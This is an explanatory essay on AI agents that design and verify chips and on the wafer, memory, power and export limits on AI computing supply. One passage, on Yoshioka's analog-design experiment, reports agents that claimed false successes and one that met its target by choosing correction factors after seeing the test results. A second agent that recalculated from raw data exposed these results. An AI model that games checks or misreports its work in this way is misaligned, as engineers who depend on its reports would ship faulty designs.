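| AlphaEvolve | working RTL | changes to the code | correctness, area and power |

An automatic score lets a program make thousands of bad attempts using few resources. This helps older search methods as much as neural networks, which is one reason annealing could compete with AlphaChip.

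However, a program can get a much better score without making the chip faster. Cheng and colleagues compared AlphaChip's score with the properties of 30 finished layouts of one design. By their figures, of two layouts picked at random, the one with the better score has shorter wires about 70% of the time. It has the smaller worst delay only about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

Other design work has no such score. Markov told Tom's Hardware that asking an AI model for the best AI chip is futile unless someone can define exactly what "best" means. These systems also don't deal with conflicts between steps. Zang and colleagues describe such tools as specialized solvers that improve one stage of a design but cannot predict, for example, how a change in the RTL will affect the wiring.

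### How much design work the systems replaced

Mirhoseini and colleagues expected AlphaChip to save thousands of hours of human effort on each new generation of chips. Even 10,000 hours is about five person-years, or just over 1% of the effort of 200 people working on a chip for two years. The project may still finish sooner if everyone else is waiting for the layout, and architects can compare more designs when a trial layout takes hours instead of months. But none of these systems took over verification, the largest job in chip design.

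These programs have no general intelligence, yet they did work that had occupied experts for months. That is evidence against a strong version of Vinge's premise that design work would resist automation. The programs also continued a long trend of automating such work. Markov points out that people once considered wire routing a distinctly human skill, and that it later became an undergraduate exercise.

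A weaker version of the premise remained plausible after this first wave of systems, because people still had to decide what a chip should do, write its new RTL and work out how to check it.

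## 2023 to 2026: language-model agents that write and check chip designs

In 2023 researchers at New York University designed a small processor, QTcore-C1, in conversation with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. According to NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, GPT-4 wrote the RTL, and the researchers then had the chip manufactured. A person had to take part in every turn of the conversation.

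Agents need much less human attention. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it edit files, run other software and read the results, so it can work for hours by itself. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts one research system of this kind from 2023, 25 from 2024, 46 from 2025 and 43 from the first eight months of 2026. Many of these systems do work that AlphaChip and similar systems left to people, such as writing and testing new RTL.

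### From 219 words to a layout

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how an agent built by the startup Verkor designed a complete processor core in 12 hours. The core, VerCore, uses RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. In a 219-word request, Verkor asked for a simple core that works on up to five instructions at once, needs at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction on average, and runs at about 1.6 GHz. Verkor also supplied manuals and Spike, a program that simulates how a correct RISC-V processor behaves.

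The agent then went through these steps:

1. It wrote a design proposal and traced, cycle by cycle, how sample instructions would move through the processor.
2. It wrote the RTL for each module, along with a test program, and corrected the module until it passed.
3. It ran whole programs on the simulated processor and on Spike, and compared the results.
4. When the two disagreed, it searched the recorded signals for the cause, changed the RTL and ran the tests again.
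5. Once the programs ran correctly, it used open-source EDA software to produce a layout, read the timing report and rewrote the parts of the RTL that were too slow.

In one test, the third value should have gone into register 2, but the processor wrote to register 5. The agent turned the recorded signals into a table and wrote a short script to compare them with the expected values. It found that the processor had carried out the instruction after a jump, which it had already fetched but should have discarded.

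The finished core reached 1.48 GHz. Kundu notes in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that nobody has manufactured it and that it was tested only in simulation. The layout uses an academic imitation of a 7-nanometre process, so a factory could not make it without further work. Five-stage cores are also a textbook exercise, and some people in the industry suspected that the language models had seen open-source RISC-V designs during training. Verkor's team called this objection specious, but its next project was a better answer because the team knew of no existing hardware for it.

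### Why conventional tools remain the judge

A language model can produce RTL that looks right but is wrong. The programs that check it always give the same answer for the same design. In a typical agent system, the model proposes a change, and a simulator, equivalence checker or timing program accepts or rejects it. If the model rearranges a network of gates and the equivalence checker finds a difference in function, the new network does not go on to placement.

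Verkor's agent once concluded that reducing the number of dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster. Fewer dependent lines can make software faster, because a processor carries out one instruction after another. But RTL describes circuits that all operate at once, and a single line with a multiplication sign can produce a slower circuit than ten lines of simple logic. The agent gave up the idea only because the timing report contradicted it.

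Liu and colleagues report that such feedback helped in two systems. RTLFixer, which returns error messages to the model, raised the share of programs with correct syntax from 73% to 93%. Stitch, which repairs faults in how blocks communicate, fixed 19 of 100 faults in its initial setting and 61 after five rounds.

These tools check only what someone specifies. VerCore was easy to judge because Spike, which someone else had written, completely describes correct behaviour. A new kind of accelerator usually has no such reference. If an agent misreads the specification and then writes both the RTL and the tests, the RTL may pass the tests even though both are wrong.

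### Designs without a textbook answer

*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes Verkor's second system, which used language models released in April 2026. The system was given research papers, some existing software and about a page of instructions. In 80 hours it designed VerTQ, an accelerator that compresses the data a language model keeps in memory while it writes an answer. Google had announced the compression method only in March. The design has 5,129 floating-point units, and the system laid it out for an FPGA with a 125 MHz clock.

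The language models for this cost 12 times as much as they had for VerCore. Verification and timing were the most expensive parts, as they often are for human teams. During testing, the agent found that its circuit for calculating exponentials was too inaccurate for some inputs and replaced it with a better one. Verkor had few servers for simulation, so it tested a whole language model on only 64 tokens, or pieces of words, at a time. The team would have liked to test 32,000.

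The agent tested a smaller circuit, which adds two 32-bit numbers, on 918,000 pairs, about one in every 20 trillion possible pairs. Random tests plus chosen special cases can still find most mistakes in an adder.

Redwood, from the Californian startup Architect Labs, is an accelerator for robots, drones and similar devices. *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano* (Buntz, 2026) reports that two human architects wrote the architectural specification and the company's AI system produced the design in less than two weeks. The design runs on an FPGA, but Architect Labs has not taped it out.

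The comparison with Nvidia's chip rests on a projection. According to iXBT's *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), Redwood produced 12.1 tokens a second on the FPGA at 250 MHz, while the Jetson produced 28 at 1,020 MHz. Architect Labs expects Redwood to produce 49 tokens a second if Samsung makes it with an 8-nanometre process, using 1.335 watts compared with the Jetson's 2.59. That would be 1.75 times the Jetson's speed and 3.4 times its speed per watt. If speed rises in step with the clock, Redwood would need to run at about 1 GHz to produce 49 tokens a second, and its memory would have to supply data fast enough.

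The fast turnaround is better supported. Architect Labs says it can change the specification and have a new version running on the FPGA in under 48 hours. The tests reached 95% coverage, and the first version moved from simulation to the FPGA showed no errors. Coverage measures how much of the design and how many of the planned situations the tests have exercised, so it does not rule out faults in situations nobody planned for.

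ArchAgent, from the University of California, Berkeley, works on architecture instead of RTL. It looks for better cache replacement policies, the rules that decide what a processor discards when its cache is full. *ArchAgent v2* (2026) describes how the first version worked. A language model wrote policies as C++ programs, each with a fixed storage limit, and a simulator measured how many instructions per cycle the processor completed with each policy. AlphaEvolve, the Google system that had earlier simplified a TPU circuit, developed the best policies further.

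Within two days, ArchAgent found a policy whose speedup on recorded workloads from Google's data centres was 5.3% better than the best earlier policy's, according to *ArchAgent* (2026). On an older set of test programs, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%. The smaller gain is not surprising, because researchers had been improving policies for those programs for years. ArchAgent reached its results three to five times as fast as people had developed the earlier policies. However, it needs a fast and accurate simulator, and an error in the simulator could lead it to a policy that works less well on a real chip.

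In November 2026 Architect Labs went further with Frostbite, a general-purpose processor. The team chose the programs that the processor had to run well, and AI agents chose the architecture, including a new instruction set. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core across 25 programs. On the 15 programs that the agents had not used for tuning, the figure was 3.83, with results for individual programs ranging from 1.15 to 23.12. Frostbite exists only as a simulated 7-nanometre design, and the company will not name the conventional core. The project shows that agents can make architectural decisions, but it is too early to tell how good these were.

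Some small designs have gone to a factory. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directed a group of AI agents on evenings and weekends. In five weeks they produced a system with mathematical proofs about every layer, from the application down to the chip. The design went into a shared manufacturing run, much like those Conway's group organized for students in 1979.

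### What AI did for Jalapeño

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a full-sized commercial accelerator, and engineers have tested working chips. Shan and colleagues count 16 months from first hiring to tape-out, while OpenAI counts only the last nine, starting from initial design in about February 2025. OpenAI says in its November 2026 account of the project that its engineers began using the model o3-mini in early 2025, so AI was available for most or all of the nine months but probably not for the earliest planning.

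People decided what kind of chip to build. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* notes that OpenAI has never said AI invented the architecture. OpenAI's engineers based it on how their own language models use memory, arithmetic and networks. For example, they chose identical chips for reading a user's request and for writing the answer, because the balance between the two tasks changes during the day.

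Broadcom did much of the remaining work. It turned the architecture into a design a factory could make and supplied the networking technology, while the manufacturer Celestica worked on circuit boards and racks. Broadcom also reused logic it already had, which would have saved time with or without AI. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) credited its models with speeding up only "parts of the design and optimization process".

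The August results give more detail. In OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the company says that AI helped its engineers compare implementations, get through design and verification more quickly, and improve arithmetic circuits. At the Hot Chips conference that month, OpenAI also gave figures:

| Part of the chip | Gain | What the percentage measures |
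|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for 16-bit numbers (BF16) | 56% | power, performance or area, compared with a human design |
| Circuit that multiplies and adds 4-bit numbers (FP4) | 21% | the same |
| Circuit that adds up 32-bit numbers (FP32) | 10% | the same |
| Vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers | 8% | reduction in area |
| Matrix unit, which multiplies matrices | 10% | reduction in area |

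The first three figures are hard to interpret because Tom's Hardware does not specify whether they refer to power, speed, area or a combination. They also cannot be added to the other figures, because the circuits they describe are parts of the larger units. The area figures are clearer, although OpenAI did not tell Shan and colleagues which voltage and temperature it had assumed.

In November, OpenAI gave the saving in the vector unit as 13% and kept its figure for the matrix unit at 10%. These newer figures count only the area of standard cells. If those cells fill about 62% of the vector unit, 13% of their area is about 8% of the whole unit, so the earlier and newer figures could both be right. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two.

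If the vector and matrix units together fill half the chip, saving 10% of their area frees about 5% of the chip. This gain is useful but small compared with the gain from a new manufacturing process. It takes little design work, however, because an agent that improves one multiplier design improves every copy on the chip.

How much time AI saved is less clear. Google's first TPU, a much simpler chip, took 15 months without language models. Shan and colleagues take the short schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit a strong team, generous spending and pragmatic decisions. Nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison, and OpenAI has a financial interest in praising the models because it sells them.

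The chip was competitive despite its short schedule. On three language models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems at peak output. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory but considered Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison. Jalapeño produced almost the same output per dollar as Rubin and more output per unit of power.

AI may have saved more work after the tape-out. A new accelerator needs kernels, the low-level programs that carry out each operation, and some of Jalapeño's are about 3,000 lines long. Within two months, the team had three more language models running well with help from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. This matters because software makes up much of the cost of chip design.

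OpenAI has also tried its models on chips that other engineers had already optimized. It reports gains of up to 14% in power, performance or area on parts of AMD's leading graphics processor, and describes this as a year's progress in under five months. Synopsys software checked that each rewritten circuit behaved the same as the original. AMD has already used some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing. The largest gain was 14%, so most were smaller, but AMD's existing circuits were a harder test than the first version of a new chip.

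The projects differ in how much people contributed and in how far the designs have come:

| Project | What people provided | Time | State of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore | 219-word request, reference simulator | 12 hours | simulated |
| VerTQ | a page of instructions, papers, software | 80 hours | laid out for an FPGA |
| Redwood | architectural specification | under two weeks | running on an FPGA |
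| ArchAgent's best policy | simulator, workloads, storage limit | two days | simulated |
| Jalapeño | architecture and much of the design | nine months, or 16 from first hiring | working chips |

The fastest projects are also the furthest from production. VerCore's twelve hours can't be compared directly with Jalapeño's nine months, because Jalapeño is far larger and had to meet the rules of a real factory.

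### Benchmark results

Researchers have tested writing RTL code more than any other design task. VerilogEval, one of the standard collections, has 156 short problems. Recent systems can solve nearly all such problems, so a high score is now weak evidence of how well a system handles larger designs. Finding faults is a harder test. On a processor with 19,000 lines of code, BluesFL identified the faulty block on its first attempt for 24 bugs, compared with seven for the best earlier method. It cost about 26 cents per bug on average. MEIC, which debugs small designs, repaired 78% of functional faults.

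Physical design, which turns gates into a layout, has been more difficult for language models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PDAGENT-BENCH*, gave 11 models 353 problems, some of them from their own earlier chip projects. These are first-attempt results for two of the strongest models:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic knowledge | 80.4% | 82.4% |
| Finding the cause of a problem | 73.3% | 76.2% |
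| Scripts for formal equivalence checks | 81.8% | 72.7% |
| Scripts for late corrections to a layout | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Scripts for Synopsys placement and routing software | 45.5% | 34.1% |
| Scripts for Cadence placement and routing software | 42.2% | 36.7% |

In about 92% of the failed scripts, the model used the right command but got its settings wrong or left them out. This suggests that the models were better at the procedure than at the details of commercial software, whose scripts and manuals are rare in public training data. Better documentation could probably solve this problem.

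Agents that had to manage a whole layout without help failed in the early stages. When Li and colleagues gave them instructions and example scripts from experienced engineers, the agents finished three small and medium-sized designs for a TSMC 28-nanometre process. All three designs met their timing targets and broke no layout rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these results are somewhat out of date.

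### Autonomy levels and measured gains

The three main vendors of design software all introduced agents in 2026. Cadence and Synopsys, but not Siemens, rate theirs on numbered scales like those for self-driving cars, with Level 5 at the top. In June, Cadence announced that it had reached Level 5, which it defines as going from specification to verification with minimal human intervention. One of its directors then told Tom's Hardware that this was "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and that most of the technology was at an advanced Level 4. Synopsys claimed Level 4 in March and later Level 5 for agents that work on long tasks.

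Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* collected the gains behind these claims:

| Company | Claimed gain | What it refers to | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | over 40 times as fast | one RTL validation loop, from five weeks to under a day | not stated |
| Synopsys | up to 50 times as fast | RTL validation, compared with its own software without agents | Synopsys |
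| Synopsys | 2 times, in select cases up to 5 times | specification to verified RTL, compared with a team that takes four to six months | Synopsys |
| Siemens | over 10 times as fast | measuring the properties of standard cells | Siemens |
| Altera, using Cadence | about 10 times "in some areas" | verification effort | Altera |
| Fujitsu, using Synopsys | 10–30% | productivity in writing RTL | Fujitsu |

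None of these figures measures autonomy, and no independent group has confirmed them. They may still be consistent with one another, because the largest ones cover the narrowest tasks. If validation takes half the time from specification to verified RTL, and an agent makes validation 40 times as fast, then by Amdahl's law the whole job becomes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/40) = 1.95 times as fast. That is close to the twofold gain Synopsys reports for this part of the flow.

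The gains are smaller and less certain in physical design. A single run of the software can take days or weeks, so an agent cannot easily try hundreds of versions. The result also seldom clearly passes or fails, because a change that improves speed may increase power or area.

Engineers use AI widely, but mostly for individual tasks. In the survey behind Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of 604 participants used AI beyond trials and pilot projects in 2026, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across verification. The most common uses were finding the causes of faults, writing tests, and measuring which parts of a design the tests had covered. The survey's definition of AI included older machine-learning methods, so the 82.8% figure does not measure how many participants used language models or agents.

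### Which steps still need people

| Step | State in late 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the product and its targets | human | all the projects above |
| Architecture | assisted | ArchAgent; Frostbite as a simulated exception |
| RTL for small, well-specified blocks | automated in demonstrations | VerCore, VerTQ |
| RTL for large commercial chips | assisted | Jalapeño, AMD |
| Writing tests and finding faults | assisted | products from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens |
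| Synthesis, placement and routing | automated by older software, which people or agents direct | Jalapeño, VerCore |
| Equivalence and layout-rule checks | automated by older software | AMD, VerCore |
| Approving a design for manufacture | human | Synopsys's policy |
| Testing and programming the first chips | assisted | Jalapeño |

Language models now do far more of the design work than Vinge's argument allowed for, including some that seemed to call for judgement, such as writing RTL and finding out why it fails. The fifth step of his argument held that machines short of human intelligence could not take over enough of this work. Krishna and colleagues expect teams with language-model agents to tape out the most complex chips in three to six months instead of 18 to 36, though no one has done this yet. They also found that human review had become the main bottleneck, so a team that produces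 designs ten times as fast may only lengthen the queue for review.

### Private data, vague specifications and missed faults

Language models learned to program from huge amounts of public code, but companies keep their best chip designs secret. Nvidia can train models on its own RTL and documentation, which a software vendor cannot do. The startup Cognichip has tried to make up for the shortage by designing some circuits itself and generating others artificially. Its product chief told Tom's Hardware that the company had more than ten million training examples (*Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*). It is hard to know whether artificial examples contain the difficult cases that engineers meet in real projects.

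Factories also restrict who may see the details of their manufacturing processes. Yoshioka could not give this information to a language model in the cloud, so *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) tested two open models on his university's own servers. Kimi K3 passed five of six tasks in analog design and MiniMax M3 passed two. Neither could find the causes of a fault from its symptoms. Large chip companies can probably negotiate secure access to stronger models, but smaller companies may have to use weaker ones.

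Vague specifications cause a different kind of failure. When Verkor left out the limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction, its agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. Architect Labs' agents first described Frostbite in a 141-page document, which the company discarded after the first RTL because many of its numbers were physically unrealistic. The agents then wrote the specification in a formal language that a proof checker can read. This removes ambiguity, but people still have to decide whether the specification describes the chip they want.

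Yoshioka's main experiment shows how faults can get past the tests. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 designed an analog-to-digital converter, a circuit that turns a varying voltage into numbers, for a public 130-nanometre process. An agent given an older design as a guide met the specification in simulation after 18.9 hours without human help. An agent given only the specification missed the required signal quality by 0.1 decibels, even after some advice from Yoshioka.

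The agents also reported false successes. One used a program that miscalculated how neighbouring wires affect each other, and reported a signal quality of 67 decibels instead of 57.7. A logic block with missing connections passed the standard comparison between layout and circuit diagram. Shortly before the deadline, another agent met the target by choosing correction factors after it had seen the test results, a method that would not work on a real chip without calibration. The most serious faults all occurred in layouts that had passed the standard checks.

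Such faults are especially concerning when only 5% of surveyed projects achieve first-silicon success, since faster design could simply bring companies to the next respin sooner. A second AI agent, however, helped people catch the false results. Yoshioka had instructed it to distrust the first agent, recalculate its results from the raw data and run the checks again. The second agent rejected the correction factors, and its recalculation helped expose the error of more than nine decibels.

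## What limits the supply of AI computing in 2026

Agents that shorten chip design increase the supply of AI computing only if design limits it. That depends partly on whether AI developers need better chips or just more of the ones they have.

### Single chips, brains and training runs

Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's top speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. The B300, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, does about 2.5 times as many, or 5 × 10¹⁵. The table divides several of the brain estimates from the 1993 debate and after by the B300's speed.

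| Estimate | Operations per second | B300s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1990s | 10¹⁴ | 1/50 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 1/5 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 4 |
| Carlsmith, top of the range from counting signals | 10¹⁷ | 20 |
| Vinge's ten-billion-fold gap | 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ | 2,000 to 200,000 |

A single site could provide even the amount of computing in the last row. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, or 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second.

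These are peak speeds for low-precision arithmetic, and real programs seldom reach them. The memory requirement may also be harder to meet than the arithmetic one. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would take 350 to 3,500 B300s, at 288 gigabytes per chip. Those chips could do more than a thousand times as much arithmetic as Carlsmith's central estimate requires.

Training needs far more chips than running a model does. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If a B300 spends 40% of its peak speed on useful work, which is an assumption, it supplies

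5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds × 0.4 = 6.3 × 10²² operations a year.

One chip would therefore need about 7,900 years for the run, and 100,000 chips would need 29 days. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. At that rate, a chip that could finish the run alone in one year is 19 years away.

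Demand for computing has also grown faster than any chip could improve. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If it kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest training runs of late 2026 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. The amount of new computing sold has grown only about 2.5-fold a year, so on these trends the largest run's share of it doubles each year, which cannot continue for long.

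### More silicon or better chips

Epoch AI measures computing in H100 equivalents, so a chip that does 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100 counts as 2.5. By this measure, the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI's sales estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei make it possible to divide this growth into more chips and faster ones:

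| | July–September 2024 | July–September 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 2.25 million | 2.70 million | 1.2 times |
| H100 equivalents sold | 1.36 million | 3.89 million | 2.9 times |
| H100 equivalents per chip | 0.60 | 1.44 | 2.4 times |

Most of Nvidia's growth in computing power that year came from using more silicon. Chip counts understate this increase because an H100 has one large logic die, while a B200 or B300 has two of about the same size in one package. Nvidia's sales of H100s, H200s and Blackwell chips rose 1.3-fold, from 791,000 to 1.01 million, but the number of dies in them rose 2.4-fold. Their total computing power rose 3.0-fold, so computing power per die rose only 1.25-fold. These figures leave out the H20, which Nvidia made deliberately slow for the Chinese market.

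Over longer periods, the number of chips and the power of each chip contribute more equally to growth in computing. Between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, the computing power sold by Nvidia and Google grew 8.1-fold, with 2.7 times as many chips, each 2.9 times as powerful. In 2026, growth in the computing power of Google's TPUs again came mainly from more chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter than in the second, and that their total computing power doubled, so each chip was about 1.2 times as powerful on average.

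AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects a similar split in the growth of the world's stock of AI computing until the end of 2027. The stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, with chips becoming 1.35 times as efficient and production 1.65 times as large each year.

All the sales figures are estimates, mostly based on company revenues, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives many of them a range of about a factor of two. But the number of dies per package is known.

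### Why each chip does more

In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's Bill Dally divided a thousandfold gain in the peak speed of the company's chips over about ten years into four factors:

16 (shorter numbers) × 12.5 (instructions that do more work) × 2.5 (finer manufacturing) × 2 (skipping zeros) = 1,000

Shorter numbers help because an 8-bit multiplier adds 64 one-bit products while a 4-bit multiplier adds only 16, and because the same connection to memory can carry more of them. The second factor is circuit design. A processor uses energy to fetch and decode every instruction, whatever the instruction does. If one instruction multiplies two small matrices instead of two numbers, the chip uses that energy once for many multiplications.

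Finer manufacturing accounts for only about an eighth of the gain in this breakdown, measured on a logarithmic scale. But Nvidia's largest chips went from about 7 billion transistors to 80 billion in the same period, and designers needed the additional transistors to fit the extra arithmetic. Dally also works for Nvidia, which designs chips and buys its manufacturing from others, so he had some reason to credit design.

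Smaller number formats, the largest of the four sources, have little or no room left to shrink. Epoch AI notes that common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Without the 16-fold gain from smaller formats, Dally's thousandfold gain would be 62.5-fold, and growth would be about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.0-fold. Future gains will have to come mostly from manufacturing and circuit design.

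A more recent comparison, between Blackwell and the H100, isolates the effect of circuit design because TSMC makes both chips with nearly the same process. Each Blackwell die does about 1.26 times as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H100. Blackwell can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot, so developers gain considerably more if their models tolerate the lower precision.

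Peak arithmetic speed also doesn't capture everything chip designers improve. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. Epoch's index for agents also includes memory and the links between chips, which often limit how fast agents run.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

TSMC makes an accelerator's logic dies from silicon wafers, then joins them to high-bandwidth memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a form of packaging called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimated how much of each input Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used for the AI chips they produced in 2025:

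| Input | World supply | Share used by the four companies |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers (3 to 5 nm) | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $31.6 billion | over 90% |

To double their output that year, the four companies could in principle have outbid phone makers for another 12% of the logic wafers. But almost no packaging or memory was left to buy, so someone had to build more capacity first.

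TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025, taking the middle of the estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the main bottleneck until early 2025, when memory replaced it. Packaging later became short again. Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026) reports what TSMC's chief executive told investors in July 2026, and Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) still described packaging as short in September.

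Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. All three makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines to equip them. Part of the demand comes from chip design, since a B300 has more than twice as much memory as an H200. The four companies' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounts for about two-thirds of the increase.

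Logic wafers have also become scarcer. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which Apple and others also use. Chen reports that TSMC's 3- and 2-nanometre capacity was short in the third quarter of 2026, and that Nvidia and Apple took most of its advanced capacity. Amazon's chip designers increased their tape-outs, but the finished designs had to wait until Amazon received more 3-nanometre capacity.

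### Power, money and export controls

A B300 can draw 1,400 watts. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold between July and September 2025 were rated at a total of about 2.1 gigawatts. A data centre needs roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because it also runs cooling, networks and other equipment. Owners therefore had to find about 4.3 gigawatts for three months of sales, which is nearly enough for four sites the size of New Carlisle.

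Even if each watt does 1.4 times as much computing each year, 2.5-fold annual growth in computing sold would still raise the power needed for each year's new chips 1.8-fold. However, TSMC's managers said on a call in January 2026 that the main bottleneck was the company's wafers, not power, because large cloud companies had planned their power five or six years earlier, according to StatementDog's summary, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC knows its own orders better than its customers' electricity contracts, so this is stronger evidence about wafers than about power.

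Buyers paid roughly $51 billion for those three months of chips, not counting servers and buildings. The 1.1-gigawatt New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion in total. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, so buying 2.5 times as much computing each year takes about 1.9 times as much money. The leading AI supercomputers fit this pattern, since their hardware costs and power needs doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. If the cost of a $35 billion site doubled every year, it would reach $1.1 trillion after five years. Investors will probably stop funding such growth before it reaches physical limits.

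American export controls mainly affect where the computing goes. Since 2022, about 72% of it has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. The controls also waste some silicon. To comply with them, Nvidia sold the H20, which does about 15% as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. In the first quarter of 2025 it sold 362,000 H20s, with the computing power of 54,000 H100s. If Nvidia had sold all of these dies as H100s, it would have supplied 18% more computing that quarter. That is an upper limit, because some of the dies may have had defects that prevented their sale as H100s.

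Smuggling offsets part of the restriction. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing.

Epoch AI names TSMC's factories, high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines as the main chokepoints in the supply of AI chips. It begins its account of the supply chain with design but does not include design among the main chokepoints.

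### From first specification to installed machines

Unlike the other limits, design time delays a new chip without reducing the output of the old one. The schedule below is for an accelerator that needs one respin. It allows 18 months for design, which is at the fast end of what Tom's Hardware considers usual and slightly longer than Jalapeño took. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies enter production about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, and assumes about three months between sale and operation.

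| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Specification to tape-out | 18 |
| Making the first chips | 4 |
| Testing them and correcting the design | 3 |
| Second manufacturing run | 4 |
| Production run, including packaging | 4 |
| Installation in a data centre | 3 |
| Total | 36 |

Halving the design time would cut the total by 25%, to 27 months. If agents cut design to three months, the fastest that Krishna and colleagues expect, the total would be 21 months. Even if design took no time, a chip would still need 18 months to reach a data centre. First-silicon success would save four months on its own, so a faster design process that produced more faults could lose much of the time it saved.

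Saving nine months is also a one-time gain. Companies work on several generations at once, so they already release chips more often than every three years. If performance per chip grows 1.6-fold a year and every generation arrives nine months earlier, the chips available at any given date are about 1.4 times as fast, but they improve at the same rate as before.

How a delay in a new chip compares with a shortage of wafers depends on how much better the new chip is. Suppose a company has enough wafers for 2 million large dies a year. It can make 2 million H100s, or a million B300s with the computing power of 2.5 million H100s. If the B300 is a year late, the company supplies 2 million H100s that year instead of the equivalent of 2.5 million, a loss of 20%. If the B300 is on time but the company gets 10% fewer wafers, it loses 10%. In this example, a year's delay loses as much computing power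 as a 10% wafer shortage lasting two years.

The result is nearly the same if memory or power is scarce, because a B300 has about twice the memory of an H200 and twice the power rating of an H100. A delay loses more computing when the new generation is a bigger improvement. If the new generation did 1.6 times as much with the same inputs, a year without it would mean 37.5% less computing from those inputs.

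The effect on the world's supply would be smaller in both cases. Nvidia sold about 61% of AI computing in the third quarter of 2025, so a 20% loss at Nvidia alone would cut the total by about 12%, or less if its competitors could use the spare capacity. If TSMC's total output of advanced wafers fell by 10%, AI companies might lose nothing, because they could outbid phone and laptop makers for the remaining wafers.

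### The case that design still matters

When wafers, memory and power are all scarce, a better design is one of the few ways to get more computing out of them quickly. Epoch AI's estimates of speed and power ratings suggest that Google's TPU v6e does about 1.8 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as Amazon's Trainium2. The manufacturing process explains little of this difference, because both chips use TSMC's 5-nanometre technology. Some of the difference reflects the chips' separate aims, since Amazon's carries three times as much memory.

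The industry also depends on very few design teams. Nvidia's chips make up about half of the AI accelerators sold by late 2025 and over 66% of their computing power. Repeating the same design keeps design costs low, but it also repeats every mistake. The flaw that lowered Blackwell's yield in 2024 affected Nvidia's whole product line, and spare factory capacity would not have corrected it.

The broadest argument, from economics, is that doubling the density of chips takes more and more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated roughly how many by dividing the research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers by the wages of skilled workers. A doubling took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling about every two years only because companies kept hiring. If they can't keep adding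 researchers, each doubling will take longer than the last, and progress will slow much as Vinge described, though not because of design alone.

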